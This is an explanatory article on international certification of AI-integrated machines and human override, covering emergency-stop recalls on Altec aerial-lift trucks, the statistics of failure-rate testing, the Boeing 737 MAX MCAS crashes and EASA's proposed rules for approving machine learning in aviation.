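# International certification of AI-integrated machines and human override of autonomous systems

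## What certification does and what a human override is

Certification is a formal statement by a public authority or an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Most countries require it, or a manufacturer's declaration in its place, before anyone may sell or operate an aircraft, a car, a ship or a medical device. A growing share of these machines are AI-integrated physical systems, whose movements or physical effects depend at least partly on an AI component, such as a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. Regulators must decide what evidence to require before such a machine goes on the market, and whether to rely on evidence that another country has already examined. Much of that evidence concerns human override, in which a person takes over control from an automated function or stops it. Override is one part of human oversight,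 the wider task of supervising a system, understanding its outputs and stepping in when needed.

A machine's override may fail when somebody needs it. In July 2026 the American manufacturer Altec filed a recall of 213 truck-mounted aerial devices, which are hydraulic booms that lift workers. The fault did not involve AI. These trucks can run their hydraulics from a battery with the engine off, and in that mode pressing the emergency stop at ground level might not stop the boom. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V310* (2026), a filing with the US road-vehicle safety regulator, Altec noticed the problem in April 2026 on a unit still in production and traced it to an incorrect wiring diagram. The company estimated that three-quarters of the recalled units had the defect. It knew of no injuries, but operators would have had no warning from the truck, and the oldest affected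 units dated from 2020.

Altec's *Important Safety Recall*, the notice to owners, sets out a test that takes two people half an hour. They put the truck in electric mode, move the boom, press the stop, then try to move the boom again. Anyone who ran the same test with the engine on could have passed a faulty truck. Two other Altec recalls describe similar problems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V810* (2025), the lower stop might not work while the upper controls were selected, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V243* (2026), the stop at the turntable left the machine moving until the operator released another control. All these machines had stop buttons, but their owners had no demonstration that the button worked in the mode, and with the controls, that an operator would be using.

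### Who certifies what

Different certificates cover different things, and aviation separates them the most. According to FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build that design consistently. The National Academies describe a separate airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the factory built the individual aircraft to the approved design and that it is in a safe condition. Airlines need their own approval to operate, and pilots need licences. An override can fail at any of these levels. Altec's wiring error, for example, was in the drawings, so a factory that followed them perfectly would have reproduced it on every truck.

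The FAA also decides early in each project which rules the design must meet, and it can write special conditions for features that the existing rules do not address. This matters for AI because few of the older rules address components that learned their behaviour from data.

The 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations (United Nations, 2016) defines two ways of certifying road vehicles. Under type approval, a national authority makes the required checks on a vehicle type and declares that it conforms. The manufacturer then certifies that each unit it sells is identical to the approved type. Under self-certification, the manufacturer certifies conformity without any prior check, and the authorities may later sample products on the market. The European Union requires type approval, while the United States relies on self-certification. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the US agency selects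 vehicles and equipment each year, buys the vehicles from dealers as a customer would, and pays independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure leads to an investigation and possibly a recall.

Under type approval, an outside examiner tests a design before it goes on sale, which delays the product. Self-certification lets manufacturers sell sooner, but outside checks come only after people are already using the product. Whether an override gets tested depends more on the regulation than on the choice of system, since examiners in both systems test what the regulation requires. If no regulation requires a stop to work in battery mode, neither an approval authority nor the people running a sampling programme have a reason to test it.

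The third arrangement is assessment by an independent body. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, distinguishes assessment by the supplier (first-party), by an organisation with an interest as a user (second-party) and by an independent accredited body (third-party). The accreditation body checks the competence and independence of certifiers. In the terminology of the international standards Kuch and Kirmes work with, only third-party assessment counts as certification, so the well-established term "self-certification" is a misnomer.

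A third-party certificate may still not apply to any particular machine. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to develop or use AI. An auditor who certifies a robot manufacturer against it examines how the company manages its AI work, and need not test the stop control on any robot. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit these management systems. Product certification follows another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and can combine inspection, audit and laboratory tests of the machine and its parts.

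Kuch and Kirmes nonetheless think highly of management certificates. They argue that scientists have not yet agreed on how to measure properties like robustness in complex models such as deep neural networks, so the only available basis for trust is a well-run organisation that monitors the conditions of use. This is a fair argument for auditing the organisation as well as the product, but it does not apply to the override, because laboratories can already measure whether a stop cuts the power and how quickly.

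Certifiers have begun to write product-level requirements for human oversight as well. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a trial scheme developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. The scheme has 62 objectives for human oversight, with 65 means of compliance, compared with two objectives for safety. These counts reflect how the developers divided up 38 source documents, and many means of compliance in such schemes are documents or processes, so a long list of objectives is weak evidence that a person could stop the machine in time.

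### How certificates cross borders

Manufacturers want each product assessed only once. Road vehicles come closest to this through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificates without repeating the assessment. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply a given UN regulation must accept each other's type approvals without further testing or documentation. If one of them finds that an approved vehicle breaches the technical requirements, it notifies the country that issued the approval, which normally has three months to have the breach corrected or withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime. Countries that have not chosen to apply the regulation are not bound by this obligation, so a European approval has no force in the United States.

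Shipping works in a similar way in principle. The flag state, where the owner registers the ship, surveys it or delegates the survey to a recognised organisation, according to the International Maritime Organization's *Surveys, Verifications and Certification*, which covers the organization's conventions. The SOLAS convention on safety at sea, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, requires other governments to give the resulting certificates the same force as their own. Inspectors in the ports a ship visits can still examine its certificates.

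In aviation, Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates when the underlying requirements meet international minimum standards. But South Africa complained in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* (2022), a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), that states still demand their own approvals, which disadvantages developing countries. The EU and the US, which have the two largest regulators, handle recognition through a bilateral agreement in force since 2011. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* lists three routes: the receiving authority accepts the other's approval outright, issues its own without technical review, or reviews selected matters according to risk. A novel AI function would be an obvious candidate for the risk-based review.

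Medical device regulators accept a shared audit of the factory more readily than another country's approval of the product. A single audit of a manufacturer can serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. But McCarty (2025) reported in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits* that the FDA cannot use these audits for premarket purposes. Britain plans to go further, according to a March 2026 timetable from its medicines and devices regulator, MHRA (2026). Subject to Parliament, some routes to market would rely on product approvals from Australia, Canada and the United States. MHRA expected its new premarket rules to take effect in 2027.

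### Four kinds of override

An authority that receives a certificate issued in another country needs to know what "override" meant in the original assessment, because engineers and lawmakers use the word for at least four arrangements.

With a veto before action, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. A surgical robot might display a planned cut and do nothing until the surgeon confirms it. Speed matters less than with other overrides because the machine does nothing by default. The weak point is the surgeon's attention, since someone who has confirmed two hundred sound proposals may well confirm an unsound one. Some systems instead act unless somebody objects within a few seconds. Speed then matters a great deal, and an assessor can learn little about such a system by testing one that waits for confirmation.

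In a takeover of control, a person starts steering the machine while it keeps moving. This kind of override demands the most of the person, who needs the skill to drive or fly and enough awareness of the situation to use it. The central measurement is takeover time, from the request or alarm until the person has effective control. A laboratory can test in an afternoon whether a steering wheel responds, but finding out how a driver performs after twenty minutes of reading requires an experiment with drivers.

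An emergency stop takes no skill and almost no understanding of the machine, so a bystander can use it. It helps only where stopping is safe, as it is for most robot arms on a factory floor. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in the outside lane of a motorway may be hit by the traffic behind it.

Remote intervention is any of these done from a distance. A person in a control room confirms, steers or stops the machine over a communications link, which adds delay and limits what that person can see. The link may drop just as the machine gets into trouble. Aviation already treats remote intervention as a matter of airworthiness. ICAO's *Annex 8 — Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022) has chapters for remotely piloted aircraft that cover the pilot's station, the command link and emergency recovery.

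Whichever kind applies, an assessor has to know where it must work and what should happen next. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as places, speeds, weather and time of day. The safe state is the predefined condition that the machine enters when it cannot continue. (The equivalent term in the international code for autonomous ships is "fallback state", and in the UN rules for driverless vehicles "mitigated risk condition".) A delivery robot's safe state may be standing still with the brakes on, provided the robot is not on a level crossing. The safe state therefore depends on the operational design domain, so a designer who adds a new kind of place to the domain has to check the safe state again.

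A safety case ties these together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the Altec trucks, one claim might be that pressing the ground-level stop halts all hydraulic movement in every power mode. The argument would be that the stop interrupts the supply in each mode, and the evidence would be the wiring diagram and a test in each mode. Whoever writes the claim this way has to list the modes. The list may still be incomplete, which is the usual objection to safety cases and the reason for having an outsider read them.

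### Why testing alone cannot settle the matter

Engineers traditionally support the software part of such an argument by tracing. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer links every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so a reviewer can find out why any line is there. Reviewers can't usefully do this for a neural network. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that the network's behaviour comes from the training process and from the weights, the numbers that training produces, and that the requirements document specifies neither. The ordinary code that runs the network is short, so a single test image may exercise all of it but reveal almost nothing about how the network will process the next image.

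The same paper also cites non-determinism, the possibility that one input yields different outputs, as a cause. This seems to be the lesser problem, because many networks return the same output for the same input once a developer freezes the weights, yet a reviewer still cannot identify which weights implement "detect a child behind a parked car".

If nobody can read the assurance off the code, the obvious alternative is to run the machine for a long time and count failures. A short calculation shows how far that goes. Suppose a machine fails dangerously with probability p in each hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean record so long that a machine with rate p would have achieved it by luck no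 more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that a machine's failure rate is below p per hour takes about 3/p hours of operation without a failure, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. This is manageable for modest claims. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or roughly four months on one machine. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours, which a hundred machines running day and night would complete in about 125 days. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

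Flight control has to meet a much stricter limit, which *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives as a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. The rule then requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft and 340 years for a thousand. Manufacturers have never met the limit by flying that long. They meet it by analysing how parts fail and adding backups, and for software they rely on the disciplined tracing that learned components undermine.

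The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble conditions of use and that the machine stays the same. Pressing an Altec stop a thousand times with the engine running would not have shown whether it worked in electric mode. In principle, a software update that changes the network's weights resets the count of test hours to zero, unless the developer can show that the earlier hours still apply.

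An override can make it feasible to demonstrate a very low rate of dangerous failure by testing. Suppose an AI controller errs dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours, and the override, including the person who has to notice and act, fails at most once in 10,000 attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this takes some 300,000 hours of operation and 30,000 trials of the override, which is expensive but possible. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A faulty sensor that misleads the controller and also feeds a false reading to the operator's display is a common-cause failure, one event that disables both a system and its backup. Such a fault can make the true risk thousands of times higher than the calculated risk.

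## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified override that failed

On the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, a single faulty sensor could cause the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down while the pilots received several misleading warnings. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people: 189 on Lion Air flight 610 in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning, and it did what its designers had specified. Boeing and the FAA had certified it on an assumption about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, but Boeing had only partly tested that assumption.

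### How MCAS moved the aircraft and how pilots could stop it

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, Indonesia's safety committee, Boeing also needed MCAS so that the MAX would handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training. Neither the flight manual nor the training covered MCAS.

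MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. The aircraft has two flight control computers, which alternate as master from one flight to the next, and the master used only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS drove the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds. It moved the stabiliser back once the reading fell, but not if a broken sensor kept the reading high.

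Pilots could counter MCAS in three ways. Thumb switches on the control wheel run the stabiliser's electric motor, and pressing them stopped or reversed MCAS immediately. But MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot let go if the reading was still high. Two cutout switches between the seats are in effect an emergency stop for the motor. Using them stopped MCAS for good but also took away the pilots' electric trim, so they had to keep flying while turning the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel beside each seat.

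Pilots instinctively pull back on the control column when the nose drops, and on other 737s this interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work against a pilot who was pulling up.

### Hazard classes and the three-second pilot

Aircraft manufacturers classify each possible malfunction by its worst effect, and the class determines how rare the malfunction must be. The usual scale, in failures per flight hour, is as follows.

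| Class | Effect | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA circular that applied to the MAX dated from 1988 and had only three classes. According to KNKT, the circular's limit for "major" was one in ten million. Boeing, however, described its major hazard as "remote", a term from the four-class scale that means one in 100,000.

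No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic condition, so a catastrophic classification would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Manufacturers usually reserve their most detailed failure analysis for the hazardous and catastrophic classes. Under the zero-failure rule, moving from major to catastrophic would multiply the required test hours by 10,000.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, explains that Boeing expected pilots to readily notice the moving trim wheel, the heavier column or the change of flight path. Boeing assumed they would trim the aircraft back at once, without exceptional skill or strength, and if the movement continued would follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes the cutout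 switches. In its guidance, the FAA told manufacturers to assume this immediate action and therefore to treat heavy control forces as brief.

In 2012 Boeing assessed malfunctions including a three-second stabiliser movement. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in its first nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted within three seconds would have faced only about 0.8 degrees. Boeing also assessed a movement to the full limit of MCAS, which was 0.6 degrees in 2012. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the same hazard classification.

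The simulator tests left out the bad angle-of-attack reading that would cause the malfunction. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly, so the test pilots felt the nose drop but received none of the warnings that the bad reading would have set off. In an actual failure, the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, would run continuously, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays would disagree.

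Boeing had some contrary evidence as early as 2012. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the outcome catastrophic. One slow response does not establish an average, but it was a good reason to repeat the test with more pilots and all the alarms.

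### Three flights with the same fault

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had flown with the same fault the evening before. An engineer in Denpasar had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read 21 degrees too high. On the flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down three times, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the movement resume almost immediately and cut it out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the remaining hour and a half. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving and helped them. Even this crew reacted more slowly than the certification had assumed. After landing, the captain reported the faulty speed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches.

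The next morning's crew therefore knew nothing about the remedy. Their stick shaker started at take-off, and MCAS activated two minutes later when the flaps were fully up. They extended the flaps again, which happened to disable MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly reversed it with the thumb switches. Meanwhile the first officer handled the radio and looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which does not deal with a moving stabiliser.

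About a minute before the end of the flight, the captain handed over control without saying how much he had been trimming. The first officer pressed the trim switches for only one to four seconds at a time. In under 50 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.4 to 0.3 on a scale where zero is fully nose-down, and he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (about 42 kg) of force. Neither pilot had used the cutout switches.

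Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. In a note, the FAA added that pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column. Ethiopian Airlines added these instructions to its manual the next day.

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off while the right one read about 15. MCAS first activated at 05:40:00 and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1. It activated again at 05:40:22, and the captain reversed this second movement with nine seconds of electric trim. The first officer then suggested using the switches,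 and the crew most likely moved them at 05:40:38. Five seconds later MCAS issued a third command, but the switches prevented the stabiliser from moving.

But the pilots left the stabiliser at 2.3, far from where it had been before MCAS activated. For the next two and a half minutes, they had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. When the first officer tried to trim by hand, he reported within seconds that it was not working. At high speed, with the pilots pulling against a badly set stabiliser, air loads can make the trim wheel too stiff to turn.

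At about 05:43:11 the crew appear to have switched the motor back on, presumably to regain electric trim, but they trimmed up only briefly. MCAS activated again ten seconds later and drove the stabiliser to 1.0, and the recordings end 23 seconds after that.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. The Ethiopian bureau gave the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB thought the bureau had paid too little attention to human performance. It took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the bureau had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022), then objected to several of the findings (NTSB, 2023). France's investigators also published separate comments, Flightradar24 reported.

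The Ethiopian crew can be faulted for not pressing the thumb switches longer before using the cutout, which would have left the aircraft much easier to fly, and for not reducing thrust. But Boeing had classified the hazard on the assumption that the correct response was obvious and needed no exceptional skill. The pilots had received a written warning and cut out the motor 38 seconds after the first activation, and they still lost the aircraft. The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but the pilots also had to reverse the nose-down trim it had already applied, and the switches disabled the quickest means of doing so.

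### Who checked the assumption

The FAA did not examine most of the MAX's design itself. US law lets it delegate certification work to qualified people and companies, and since 2009 Boeing has held an authorisation under which selected employees check compliance on the FAA's behalf. A 2011 US government audit found that such delegates had made about 90% of the compliance decisions for one manufacturer's new aircraft. FAA rules require the agency's own staff to handle unusual or safety-critical matters, but someone must first recognise them as such. A function classed as "major" was less likely to attract attention.

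Boeing certified the MAX as a derivative of earlier 737s, adding it to a type certificate that the FAA first issued for the 737-100 in 1967. This let Boeing reuse some earlier analyses and tests and concentrate on what had changed.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that FAA staff knew too little about it to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House committee's majority accused Boeing of withholding important information about MCAS and described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. An advisory committee appointed by the US transportation secretary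 was more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have made it safer.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can follow its procedures and still approve a bad assumption that its own guidance supplied. This was the NTSB's main concern. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger when they predict how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking such predictions. In 2002, an FAA and industry study had already found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

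Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board*, for the Associated Press, that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. Boeing still redesigned the software, and said in its statement on the Indonesian report that MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counter with the column. These changes make the aircraft less dependent on pilots responding quickly, which suggests that more training alone would have been a poor remedy.

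The FAA's acting head at first defended the certification, telling the Senate in March 2019 that the agency had followed its normal process, spent 110,000 hours on the work and taken part in 297 test flights. The House committee responded that the rules were at fault if an aircraft type could comply with them and still crash twice. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required the new software, revised procedures and simulator training for pilots.

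### What other countries had accepted

Indonesia, Ethiopia and the EU had all accepted the MAX after the FAA certified it. In this step, called validation, the importing country's authority reviews the original certificate in as much depth as it chooses, then issues or accepts an approval of its own. An authority that selects topics for review by risk, as the EU and US agreement allows, would have had little reason to select a function that Boeing had classified as major. The same mistaken assumption that lowered the evidence required in the United States could therefore reduce scrutiny abroad.

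After the second crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the accident, and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two accidents.

The European regulator, EASA, also declined to rely on the FAA for the return to service. It insisted on approving the design changes itself, reviewed related flight control functions and flew its own tests, as Canada did. EASA and Canada's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. They also let pilots disconnect a falsely activated stick shaker so that it would not distract the crew, a step the FAA had not included. China approved the modified aircraft in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023.

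### The rules that changed

The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate findings on critical systems until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The last requirement is the most important for an override, although its value depends on what the FAA accepts as validation.

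The Act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. In December 2022, Congress relaxed this rule for the two MAX versions still awaiting certification. In exchange, it required Boeing to fit the MAX fleet with an additional way to check the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings.

In August 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system safety for large aircraft. The rule now includes the hazardous and major failure classes and explicitly prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Manufacturers still have to predict what the crew will do before assigning a class.

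## Machine learning in aircraft: Europe's proposed approval method

Investigators could trace each movement of the stabiliser back to MCAS's design because engineers had written the rules it followed, but a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image contains no such rules. EASA set up a task force in 2018 to plan for AI in aviation, including what other evidence it could accept. It published guidance on AI that assists people in December 2021 and added AI that acts under supervision in March 2024. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 but had not finalised them by September 2026. Manufacturers need not wait for final rules, because EASA was already applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023).

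### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has relative to the person using it. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Level 0 covers background analysis with no direct user and no link to a decision. The higher levels have sublevels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains them roughly as follows.

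| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Improves the person's information (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | Makes every decision and can ignore the AI |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides and acts, towards the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Supervises and can override at any moment |
| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted (3A) or has no role (3B) |

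At level 1, the AI makes suggestions, and a pilot overrides it by doing something else. The danger is that the pilot trusts a bad suggestion. At level 2, the AI is already acting, so the pilot has to notice the error, stop it and perhaps undo its effects. *Inside Unmanned Systems* described an example from the 2024 guidance in which the crew can override and disconnect the system at any time. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 could also disconnect MCAS at any time, which is a reason to ask what state an aircraft will be in when its crew disconnects the system.

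Descriptions of level 3B differ. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans cannot override such a system, whereas the blog post describes it as having no human involved. An unsupervised aircraft could still have a stop command for a controller on the ground, so an assessor would need to know whether the design includes one.

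EASA adjusts the required evidence to the severity of a failure as well as to the system's level, because bad advice from a system at a low level can be as dangerous during a landing as a bad command.

### Learning assurance step by step

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V, with requirements running down the left side and tests up the right. EASA's method for machine learning, called learning assurance, adds a second V to make a W. The first V produces a trained model, and the second turns it into software that runs on the aircraft. One worked example in EASA's 2024 guidance is a visual landing system that the agency studied with the company Daedalean. The steps below use a simplified system of this kind, in which a neural network locates the runway in images from an onboard camera.

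**Operational domain.** The developer first lists the conditions in which the network has to work, such as distance from the runway, approach angle, light and visibility, with a range for each. These ranges set measurable limits within which the network must meet a performance requirement. EASA uses the limits as a partial substitute for tracing. A reviewer cannot link an output to a rule, but can check whether the network produced it under the declared conditions.

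**Data requirements.** The developer then specifies which images to collect, how people should label the runway in them and how to check the labels. The developer divides the images into separate sets for training the network, comparing versions of it and running the final test. The developer also records where each image came from and analyzes how well the images cover the domain.

It is hard to show that the whole domain has been covered. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) discusses two of EASA's objectives for coverage, DM-08 and LM-16. The agency wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Splitting each parameter into ten ranges produces a million boxes for six parameters and 10 billion for ten. The developer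 can exclude boxes that describe impossible conditions, such as bright sunlight at midnight, and merge others, but has to justify each choice. Checking every box would still miss any condition that nobody thought to list, such as low sun reflecting off a wet runway.

Engineers choose the network's structure and training settings, then let an algorithm adjust the weights until the outputs match the labels. The evidence is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training, and the network's results on the training and comparison images. A network that does much better on the training images than on the comparison images has probably memorised some peculiarities of the training images.

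**Model verification.** The team tests the finished network on images that were not used to develop it, and checks robustness by adding blur, noise or dirt on the lens. These tests give error rates, with statistical limits on how far the true rates might differ.

Under the zero-failure rule, a developer needs about 30,000 independent images without an error to show that the network misplaces the runway in fewer than one in 10,000. But a camera that supplies 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would still allow about 11 bad images every hour. The system can correct for an isolated error by combining successive images, but not if the same glare affects a hundred in a row. Because images from one approach can share such conditions, a tester should not count a hundred of them as a hundred independent trials. The developer has to make a separate argument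 for how errors per image translate into failures per flight.

During implementation, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. They often round the weights to save memory. Rounding can change some outputs, so they compare the installed version with the original. They also measure its speed and memory use on the real hardware.

Finally, independent reviewers recheck the data and training records to confirm, for instance, that no test images slipped into the training set. The team then tests the complete system against its original requirements. These checks produce a verification report and a list of unresolved problems, which feed into the aircraft's wider safety assessment.

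All this gives a regulator far more evidence than a demonstration flight would, but the evidence is still statistical. An earlier study for EASA, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, concluded that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." Such evidence is tolerable where a failure would be a nuisance, but image tests cannot demonstrate the far lower failure rate required where a failure would be catastrophic. Halldale quotes EASA as saying it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers will have to train any new version offline and put it through a controlled change process.

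### What EASA proposes on override

The November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would create a set of specifications called DS.AI. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-rules blog, DS.AI.010 limits the specifications to levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and DS.AI.130 covers risk assessment. The post describes DS.AI.170, on human-centred design, as requiring explanations operators can use, shared awareness of the situation, and provisions for dividing tasks and managing errors.

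EASA's September paper lists alerting, override, recovery, training and responsibility as parts of a "clear and workable human role". It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. If the FAA had pressed Boeing on that question, the simulator tests of MCAS might have included the stick shaker and the disagreeing displays. But the paper sets no maximum takeover time or pass mark for pilot trials. The framework covers cockpits, control towers and maintenance hangars, so a single figure would make little sense, and the numbers would have to come from the rules for each field or from individual projects.

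For level 3, EASA has so far published only ideas. EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue of its concept paper in June for comment until 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to advanced automation and to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to mefby, the paper describes two forms of oversight for this level. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do. EASA intends both forms to satisfy the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement.

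Remote oversight relies on alerts, because a person who has not been watching has no other reason to act. A network that assigns high confidence to a wrong output may never trigger an alert. Delegated oversight avoids the problem of human inattention by having a machine supervise the other machine, though it is debatable whether this counts as human oversight. It may still be safer in an emergency that leaves two seconds to respond.

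Under the third issue, EASA might also lower an AI system's required assurance by one level if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument for this is that strict rules can keep a useful safety device out of aircraft. Because the benefit is hard to prove before the device is in service, EASA would let developers collect data in "shadow operations", which presumably means running the system alongside normal flights without letting it control anything.

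### The second proposal and the pilots' objections

The 2025 specifications are generic. EASA has said a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules, and 120magl gives 2026 as the planned year. EASA appears not to have published it by 2 December 2026, when its consultation list showed no new proposal on AI.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft certification to air traffic controller licensing. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the first consultation would last three months, but EASA's records show that it lasted four, until 10 March 2026. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows this phase of the work running to 2027.

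Pilots' associations have objected to the direction of the rules. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and worries that an AI system might invent an answer when it reaches the limits of its domain. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a position paper written with the international pilots' federation, also calls for humans to keep full control. These objections may be sound even though pilots have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs.

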